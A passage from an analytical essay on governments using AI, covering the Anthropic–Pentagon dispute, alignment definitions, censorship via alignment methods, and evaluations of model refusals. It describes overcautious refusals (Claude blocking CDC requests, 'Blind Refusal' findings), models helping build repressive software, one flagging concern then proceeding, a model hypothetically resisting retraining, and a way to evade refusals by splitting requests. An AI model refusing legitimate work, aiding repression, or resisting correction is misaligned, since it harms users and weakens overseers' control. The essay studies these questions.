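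The remaining standard is international. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government that interferes with privacy must have a legitimate aim and a clear, public legal basis. The interference must be necessary and proportionate, and an independent body must authorise and oversee it. Preventing terrorism is a legitimate aim, but the IJOP fails the other tests because it collected data on everybody in the region and no independent body supervised it.

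China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so its government can say that it never fully accepted the standard. The lack of ratification weakens the legal claim more than the moral one, and it also affects the remedy. Human Rights Watch asked foreign governments for sanctions and export controls because no vendor or court inside China was going to stop the police from using the technology.

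### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

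That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

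Only the argument about surveillance law is about misuse. An unreliable weapon can kill the wrong person even when its commander has good intentions, which is closer to what the Google DeepMind researchers call a mistake. Anthropic had a similar worry about surveillance, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

Both limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

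On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

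Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

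### Two courts disagree

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted unlawfully. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's main memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but neither side disputed that the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

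Lin pointed to several signs that officials did not fear sabotage. They had threatened to declare the company essential a few days before they declared it a danger. On 4 March, after the designation, the official who had written the memo told Amodei in an email about a contract, "I think we are very close here." The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but held that it could not punish Anthropic.

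On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives two practical reasons. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon was also unsure that the model would work when needed, because a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

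The judges in the majority rejected the free speech claim that had succeeded in San Francisco. They found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. They added that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

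Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

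The wording of the two statutes may explain part of the disagreement. The statute at issue in San Francisco concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one at issue in Washington covers "any person" who might sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it. An American company that openly refuses a contract term does not look much like an adversary, but it certainly falls under "any person". The government had made a similar point after its August defeat, arguing that the designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

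The courts also saw the same events differently. Lin describes one episode in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also apparently raised a question about the military operation with a software vendor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents seem weak grounds for treating a company as a security risk, though they are reasonable grounds for buying from someone else.

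On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

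Both courts considered how the government may treat a supplier, and neither had to decide whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be lawful.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract and says the contract protects three "red lines", against mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract includes the phrase that Anthropic had refused to accept.

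| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Use within the company's policy | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
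| Company's means of checking | None | Cloud-only access, filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and staff with security clearance |

OpenAI added the surveillance wording on 2 March, after criticism of its first version. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messaging that week raised more questions about how far it would go to please the government.

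The added wording is in one respect stricter than Anthropic's, because it forbids deliberate monitoring of Americans even when it isn't "mass" monitoring. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may allow an agency to collect data on Americans while looking for something else. The weapons clause is weaker, because the Pentagon writes the policy that determines when it applies. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate".

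OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, disputes this. They note that the opening clause permits all lawful purposes under "applicable law", with no date, and they think a court would probably apply whatever law was in force at the time. The published text supports OpenAI's reading more strongly on weapons, where it cites a dated version of the directive, than on surveillance, where it only names the main statutes.

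Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, puts less weight on the wording. Writing for himself in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* on the blog Windows on Theory, he argues that the real test will be the safeguards the company builds. He says they need not be perfect, because mass surveillance has to happen at scale, and a filter that misses some requests could still catch the pattern. He also points out that the contract does not involve domestic agencies such as ICE or the FBI.

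These safeguards make it harder to explain the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic by technical risk. The Pentagon said it feared that a vendor could interfere with a model during an operation. Anthropic could not do that after deployment, whereas OpenAI runs the filters on its own model. A defender of the designation could answer that the Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's filters but had not reached agreement with Anthropic on terms.

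### Private limits and an elected government

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If Congress has permitted a kind of surveillance, a firm that blocks it replaces an elected body's decision with its own. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. He objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". A Pentagon official said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Understandably, a commander would not want to depend on that call.

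Amodei conceded part of this. He said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another vendor. Refusing to sell is a much weaker power than governing because the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors to choose from.

The democratic objection is therefore strongest when a government cannot replace the vendor, or when all vendors impose the same limits. OpenAI says several other leading laboratories generally share its red lines. If every capable model had the same restriction, it would work much like a law that nobody had voted for. Some people who would welcome that restriction might object if the companies agreed to restrict tax audits of the rich.

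Even then, the objection would justify a statute specifying what vendors must supply, passed in public by legislators whom voters can remove, but it is a poor argument for punishing one company without a hearing. A standard also stops working if the customer can ruin anyone who applies it. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a smaller firm might have given in before the deadline.

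Company terms are also weak because they change under pressure. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions when the Pentagon asked, and OpenAI rewrote its surveillance clause within days of a public outcry. Both companies' surveillance limits protect only Americans, although US law lets the government conduct mass surveillance of foreigners abroad. Those people also have a right to privacy under the international standard that the IJOP violates.

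### When the law lags behind the technology

The best argument for private limits is that "lawful" can include things no legislature considered. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten describes two gaps in American surveillance law. Agencies may not deliberately collect Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep and run targeted searches on those they obtain incidentally, for example while tapping an undersea cable in search of terrorists. They may also buy data from companies and analyse it more or less as they like. The main exception is certain phone location data, which the Supreme Court protected in 2018.

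Until recently, the cost of reading the data limited what agencies could do with it. Suppose an agency lawfully buys a billion private messages. People reading one every ten seconds would need about 2.8 million hours, or nearly 1,600 working years. If a language model could read each message for a hundredth of a cent, the job would cost $100,000. The model could also recognise criticism of the government in messages that never name anyone, which a keyword search would miss. The purchase would be as lawful as before, but the agency would get a result that only a very large secret police force could previously have produced.

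Narrow official definitions can hide the gap. The guest authors recount that a director of national intelligence once told Congress under oath that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans. The agency was gathering such data, but officials used the word "collect" only for searching it. What a contract forbids as "mass surveillance" depends on how the term is defined, so OpenAI's explicit mention of bought data is a stronger safeguard than its original general promise.

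The law does sometimes correct a government's conduct after the fact. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers claimed that he could authorise the bulk collection of telephone and internet records without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign, the government later moved the programme under court supervision, and Congress eventually ended it. This correction took more than a decade and depended on leaks and on officials who objected, though a defender of "all lawful uses" can reasonably say that this is how a democracy should correct itself. Automation could remove many of those officials from the process, whether or not the model that replaces them would refuse.

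In one of the guest authors' examples, an agency uses AI to give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. If the Pentagon built the scores from data it had bought, both companies' terms would forbid it. American statutes would mostly permit it, if the guest authors read them correctly. Whether it was constitutional would be uncertain until somebody brought a case, which is hard for a person who does not know that the score exists. It would almost certainly fail the international test, because scoring a whole population for loyalty is neither necessary nor proportionate to any legitimate aim.

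All four standards would apply to the same database, but they protect the people in it very differently. A vendor that objects can end its contract, but the Pentagon can then look for another vendor. Only a statute or a court ruling would bind every agency and supplier, and residents of Xinjiang had no independent court to ask for a ruling.

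## Whether a model that obeys its government is aligned

Contracts, statutes and courts restrain the people who run an AI system. A developer can also build limits into the model itself, so that it refuses some orders even when its operator's contract allows them. Whether such limits make a model better or worse aligned depends on what alignment means.

One common meaning of "aligned" comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who set it out in 2018 and calls it intent alignment. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". An assistant that misunderstands a request or lacks a fact can therefore still be intent-aligned. The definition also doesn't require the person giving the instructions to want anything good.

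Suppose a secret police officer asks a model to find out who printed a banned leaflet. Like a good assistant, an intent-aligned model compares typefaces, asks whether the officer also wants the distributors identified, and warns that the evidence for one name is weak. If the model names the wrong printer, it has made a mistake but is no less aligned, and a more competent model would put the real printer in greater danger.

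Intent alignment would help when the problem is that a model follows instructions too literally. An intent-aligned model with enough information would have kept the veterans' department's internet contract, because nobody wanted to lose it. But intent alignment would not have saved the Colfax documentary, because Justin Fox said under oath that he agreed with ChatGPT's answer.

The difficulty is who "you" refers to. Christiano's usual example of misalignment is an AI that works against humanity as a whole, perhaps because it wants to fill the world with paperclips. People's disagreements with one another hardly matter in that case, but they matter a great deal when a government uses the AI on its own citizens.

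### Officials who disobeyed

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who defended his company's safeguards for the Pentagon, expects developers to succeed in building obedient AI and worries about what governments will do with it. He explains why in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, a June 2025 essay published by Windows on Theory. He defines technical alignment as solved when AI systems follow both the words and the intent of their instructions and report truthfully on their reasoning and actions. A system that meets this definition could still carry out a harmful order.

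Barak argues that governments are unlikely to choose AI that leaks or refuses, although people who leaked or refused have been essential to protecting the public. He gives three examples. Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, was the source known as Deep Throat in the Watergate scandal. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed its mass surveillance in 2013. Stanislav Petrov was a Soviet officer whose computers signaled an American missile attack in 1983.

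Petrov is the weakest example. Barak describes him as refusing to launch a nuclear weapon, but Petrov's job was to report attacks, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. They presumably didn't want to start a war by mistake, so an obedient AI with equally good judgement might have done the same. But Felt and Snowden acted against what the people in charge wanted, so an obedient AI in their place would have kept quiet.

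Badly specified goals are a separate problem from obedience. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) also treats obedience as the danger, but its examples include trading programs and video recommenders that pursued the wrong target. Better targets would fix those systems but not Barak's obedient agents, which would already understand exactly what the official wants.

As remedies, Barak proposes that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions and not become rubber stamps. He thinks every AI in government should follow a specification that puts the constitution and other laws first, and that the public should be able to obtain the AI's prompts and messages through freedom-of-information requests. He would also like society to gain experience with AI in commerce before governments depend on it.

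The arrests in Woodburn show how little human review may achieve when officers have a daily target. Open records would help more, since Judge McMahon was able to reconstruct the humanities cuts from emails and spreadsheets. But American law lets agencies withhold classified files and many police records, which matter most for surveillance, and records usually come out after the harm is done. Barak's proposal to put the law first could prevent some harm, and legal scholars have developed it in much more detail.

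### When better control helps the wrong people

If governments can misuse obedient AI, then research that makes AI more obedient has a cost. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung work this out for AGI in *Misalignment or misuse?*, where they define AGI as AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive ability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a system could overpower humanity if it tried.
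2. If its goals differ from those of its designers, it may well try, because power and resources help with almost any goal.
3. If it reliably does what one group wants, that group could use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Nobody can carry out a complicated plan using a system they can't control, so misuse on that scale requires a fair degree of alignment.

A technique for controlling AI more precisely may therefore lower the risk of an AI takeover and raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

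To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose rigging an election takes ten steps, and a poorly controlled model does what the plotters intend at each step 80% of the time. The plan then works about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). If better training raises 80% to 99%, the plan works about 90% of the time. The same training would make the model much less likely to act in ways its operators don't intend.

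Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find this pattern in methods that developers already use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to everyone, including people with bad aims. Training for harmlessness counteracts this effect, but a small amount of further training can undo that training. Researchers can also use representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, to make the model more or less honest.

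The conflict is not a logical necessity, and they describe several ways it might be avoided:

- Developers could align the system with everyone whose interests count morally. In principle, no outsiders would then be left to oppress, but anyone who controls the training could still substitute narrower aims.
- They could align it with people's goals at one moment, without making it follow later changes. Such a system would be less useful for a long plot, but it could become misaligned as people's legitimate goals change.
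- They could give it limited goals, or build it to follow narrow habits instead of making plans. It might then be misaligned without seeking much power.
- They could make its goals harder for hostile users to change, or monitor and restrict it without relying on its goals at all.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more weight on social measures, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying who is liable for harm. These could reduce both risks at once.

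They accept that much of this is speculative, and many researchers dispute the first two premises, but the government cases do not depend on those premises. Robodebt's formula divided by 26 without any alignment research, so better alignment methods could hardly have made it easier to misuse. By contrast, training ChatGPT to follow instructions made it useful to DOGE as well as to a museum. Before such training, a language model mostly just continues whatever text it receives, and Fox would have struggled to sort 1,160 grants with one.

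### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Governments and companies already use alignment methods for political control. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, collect cases from each stage of building and running a model:

| Stage | Ordinary use | Political use |
|---|---|---|
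| Choosing the training data | Removing pornography and junk | Chinese companies filter out text containing politically sensitive keywords |
| Training the model's behaviour | Teaching it to refuse to explain bomb-making | China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning ideology or criticism of the Communist Party |
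| Filtering answers as people use the model | Blocking dangerous output | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of President Xi Jinping with a refusal |

Private owners can do this too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model, Grok. Changes to Grok's hidden instructions apparently shifted its politics, but the company could not control the effects very precisely. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler.

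Every alignment method changes what a model will write, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They count a use of these methods as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They want alignment research to continue, and they call for outside audits, competition between models and more public awareness.

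One objection is that censors don't need alignment methods because a government can ban foreign models. A ban does remove a source of information, but a trained model can supply the government's version in its place.

Some of these cases come from newspaper reports, but researchers have also measured the models' behaviour. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that models developed in China refused political questions substantially more often than models developed elsewhere. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same requests and changed only the country. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than one about a foreign or fictional place. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even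 when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

General caution would not explain these differences. They match earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors often tolerate criticism but suppress posts that might lead people to gather. The experiments cannot show whether regulation caused the pattern. They show that training a model to refuse does not necessarily protect people from the state, since a model that won't help citizens organize a march is doing what a censor would want.

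### Three designs and one order

A developer who wants a model to be safe in a government's hands can choose from at least three designs. The simplest is a model that obeys its operator.

Another option is to have the model obey only within the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents in high-stakes government work. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which serve their boss loyally and break the law whenever that helps. Fear of prison can deter human officials from following a criminal order, but it doesn't deter an AI. An AI agent's victims may also have no legal remedy. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, but may have nobody to sue if an AI agent runs the prison and does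 the same, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person".

O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress could fund only those government AI agents that pass a test of whether they follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan prefer laws to values chosen by a company because elected legislatures make laws and courts interpret them.

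Under the third design, the model refuses to help anyone gain or keep power illegitimately, even when the law allows it. Anthropic took this approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave and why. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests even from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can hold the people in power to account, and whether those people are acting openly. OpenAI rules out the use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance in its equivalent document, the Model Spec. It also ranks its own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions above users' instructions.

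Suppose a commander in a US federal police agency gives a model access to street-camera footage, driving-licence photographs and phone-location data bought from a company. The commander orders the model to list everyone who attended Saturday's protest outside the courthouse. The protest was lawful, and nobody committed a crime there.

| Design | Likely response | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
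| Obey the operator | Produces the list and marks doubtful matches | A new instruction |
| Obey within the law | Asks for the legal basis and refuses if there is none | A specific crime to investigate, or a statute allowing such lists |
| Refuse to help illegitimate power | Refuses, perhaps offering an estimate of the crowd's size | Good evidence of a legitimate purpose and outside oversight |

The law-following model faces the hardest legal questions. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. If the commander mentions some graffiti from the week before, the model has to decide whether that justifies listing thousands of people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the model might predict how a court would rule, without counting on tricks such as hiding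 evidence from the judge. They acknowledge that many rules binding officials never come before a court. People on a secret list, for example, don't know they have anything to challenge.

Existing law may also fail to account for the scale at which a model can carry out the order. An officer who recognises a few faces in a crowd does little harm, but a model can identify the whole crowd. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more generally that laws written for people may be inadequate when an act is harmless at human speed and scale but harmful at a machine's.

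A strictly law-following model might at first have often disobeyed the government in Xinjiang, because much of the surveillance there violates Chinese law, according to Human Rights Watch. The government could then have changed the law to make the model comply. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral ones.

The third design could still protect the protesters after a change in the law, but only if the model judges legitimacy well. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so a specialised model for a government could follow different rules. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Claude could refuse to compile the list, but unlike Snowden, it would not tell the protesters that somebody had asked for one.

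A careful commander could get around both kinds of refusal by splitting the work into separate requests, none of which mentions a protest. The commander might ask the model to sharpen some photographs in one request, match faces for "visitor management" in another, and add addresses to a table of names in a third.

### What happens when researchers ask

Andy Hall, a political scientist, tested something close to this in March 2026. *The Dictatorship Eval* gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of historical authoritarians, such as building a mass surveillance system or spreading disinformation. Some scenarios involved company bosses rather than governments. The requests came at six levels of difficulty, from blunt orders to routine programming jobs on software with an obviously repressive purpose. Other language models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as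 resistance.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When the request was spread over several turns of conversation, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, while DeepSeek complied every time.

These differences largely disappeared in the programming jobs, where all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 refused a direct request for a system to disrupt protests and identify organisers by their faces, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude added a logging feature to software that gave worse answers to a company's critics.

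Under the developers' rules, some of this compliance may count as misalignment. If a model fixes the database without recognising what it is for, the Google DeepMind researchers would probably call that a mistake. But in one case Claude flagged "a significant concern" about the code and did the work anyway. That looks more like misalignment in the narrow sense, because the model had apparently recognised that the work conflicted with what its developer wanted. If the developer had wanted it to obey every operator, the same response would have been aligned.

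Hall had not yet checked the scores against human judgements. The models ran without the instructions an agency might add, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since. An official might also have a customised model, or engineers who know how to bypass its refusals. The results are therefore a better guide to what an ordinary user could get in early 2026 than to what a government can get now.

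Other tests examine how models respond to citizens' requests. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, report that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. A post about the research, Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026), links it to Hall's results and previews a follow-up study in which models again deferred too much to authority when users asked for help evading authoritarian measures like those in Hall's scenarios.

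In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten commercial models. It found that the models refused on average 14% of requests for material criticising leaders and governments in permissive countries, but 34% of such requests about restrictive countries. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles but not one against Thailand's king or China's leader.

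Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a law-following model working there might have to refuse the pamphlet. But the Board sent its requests from Australia to computers mainly in the United States, where Thai law does not apply. If the models refused because of local law, they applied that law far too widely.

There is still little evidence on official orders. Of these studies, only Hall's gave models the kind of task a repressive official might set, and none involved a real agency. A good score on such a test would not have protected the humanities grants, because Fox's questions looked harmless.

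### The case against refusal

A model often knows too little to judge an order, an objection that Hall sets out fairly. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an honest administrator or from a censor, and the model may not have the facts to tell which. The refusals in *Blind Refusal* suggest that models also misjudge rules when they do have the facts.

Even a model that is fairly accurate at spotting unlawful orders would refuse many lawful ones. Suppose an agency gives a model 100,000 orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful, and the model refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and only 2% of the lawful ones. It would refuse 90 unlawful orders and 1,998 lawful ones, so about 96% of its refusals would be mistakes. Some of those mistakes could delay a benefit payment or a search for a missing child, and the agency would soon want a more compliant model. A better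 design might send doubtful orders to an independent official instead of blocking them, which would mean about 2,100 reviews a year. That would work only if the official had time to review the orders and the power to reject them.

Another objection is that nobody elected the companies that decide when a model should refuse. The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the same issue, but limits trained into a model are harder for a customer to see and negotiate than limits in a contract. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention the backlash after Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, an episode that made many people distrust companies' attempts to build values into models. Having models follow the law avoids some of these disputes but turns others into disputes over who interprets the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether requiring government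 AI to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch. If the president's reading prevailed, a law-following model would have treated the humanities cuts as legal, as the administration did, until a court ruled otherwise.

Many alignment researchers worry most about the objection that refusal could weaken human control. They want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people who can correct a system can also redirect it to a bad purpose. A system that resists changes to its goals is harder to misuse but more dangerous if those goals are wrong.

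In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even where Claude judges that doing so would be ethical, because flawed training could have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing.

Keeping humans in charge does not settle whether a model should write the protest list, because the commander, the protesters and the judges are all human. Hall recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would go to jail rather than follow an unconstitutional order. A person who refuses such an order is not trying to take over the government, and neither is a model that declines to write the list. Deceiving the commander, sabotaging the agency's computers or resisting shutdown would be different. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction, allowing Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector but not to deceive or sabotage the people responsible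 for it.

That seems a reasonable compromise while nobody can reliably check a model's values, but a model that accepts retraining will stop refusing once whoever controls its training wants it to. Its refusal can protect the protesters from a commander who rents it, but not from a government that owns it or can force the developer to change it. A model that resisted retraining might protect them even from that government, but nobody could correct it if its judgement were wrong.

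## Other ways of sorting these harms, and the case for keeping the split

Researchers separated misuse from misalignment mainly to deal with catastrophes, and there is a good case for the split for that purpose. The developer has to keep dangerous abilities away from a user who is trying to cause harm, but has to guard against the AI if the AI is the one trying. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind organise their plans around this difference. For example, they would stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights, but would also treat the model like an untrusted employee in case training had failed to align it.

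They set mistakes and structural risks aside for reasons that make sense at that scale. A mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering should work: testing the system, introducing it in stages, and keeping it out of places where one error could be disastrous. Structural risks are a much bigger group, and each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that no developer can create alone.

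This reasoning is weaker when the harm is a wrongful debt. Shah and colleagues note that severe harm from human mistakes is rare partly because "severe" is a high bar. Robodebt sent debt notices to over 500,000 people and still fell far below that bar. A government can also create norms and institutions, so it has less excuse than a developer for leaving structural risks to others.

Many rival schemes keep some version of the split between misuse and misalignment. Several of those surveyed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) have one heading for people who use AI maliciously and another for AI that escapes control. But the split leaves a lot out. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from published documents, codes each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it comes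 before or after deployment. The most common combinations are a human acting on purpose after deployment (18%) and an AI causing harm unintentionally after deployment (14%). These are close to the traditional categories of misuse and accidents, and together they make up only about a third of the database. The percentages are shares of the risks people have written about, so they don't measure how often harm happens, and some risks fall outside both groups because a document didn't specify the cause.

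### Did anyone want it to happen?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, asked other researchers to stop using the older version of the split without caveats. ("X-risk" is existential risk, such as human extinction.) Krueger argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses the people who built and deployed the technology, although they should have known better and some almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that somebody wanted the disaster, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger thinks most existential risk from AI comes from this behavior, and compares it to climate change.

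Several people defended the split in the comments. Rob Bensinger called the concepts "very natural", even if the names are not ideal, because when an AI does something terrible, its developers either intended it or didn't. He classed the case of a would-be dictator who fails to control the AI as an accident, since that person's aims didn't affect the result. Steven Byrnes added that newcomers keep assuming a deadly AI must be following somebody's orders, so researchers need words for an AI that isn't. A commenter called zeshen compared AI to guns, whose harms need different remedies. Better safety rules can prevent an actor from firing a real gun in place of a prop, but school shootings call for new laws and better security, and wars call for better relations between countries. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns.

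The disagreement narrowed as they talked. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. If two countries' AI systems fight a war and humanity dies in the crossfire, each system may have done what its generals asked, without malice on either side. Krueger explained that the main objection was to treating the two categories as the only options. They still differed over intention. Krueger insisted that "A known side-effect is not an accident," and asked whether people intend only the results they seek, or also those they can predict.

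That is the difficulty with Robodebt. In its later years the people running it wanted savings, and had good reason to know that false debts came with them. By Bensinger's test they did not intend the harm, and by Krueger's it was no accident. A five-step scale from law handles this better. It appears in a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Jess Whittlestone and a co-author. The cases in the last column are a rough fit:

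| Step | What the person knew | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | The police app in Xinjiang; the humanities grants |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm was a side effect | Robodebt in its later years |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | Robodebt at the start, for officials who had read the legal advice |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | The IRS's audits of tax credit claimants |
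| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Perhaps police forecasts before anyone had described the feedback loop |

Bensinger reasonably objected to words like "recklessness". An engineer who doesn't feel reckless will assume the warning is for somebody else, and arguments about people's psychology distract from the properties of the AI. An investigator can partly avoid the first problem by asking what officials had read and when, since agencies keep records. But the scale is only for grading people, so an engineer can't use it to find out whether Amsterdam's welfare model was biased.

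### Harms with more than one cause

Every step on that scale assumes that one person's conduct mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are interested in situations where changing one person's conduct would leave the danger about the same. They compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

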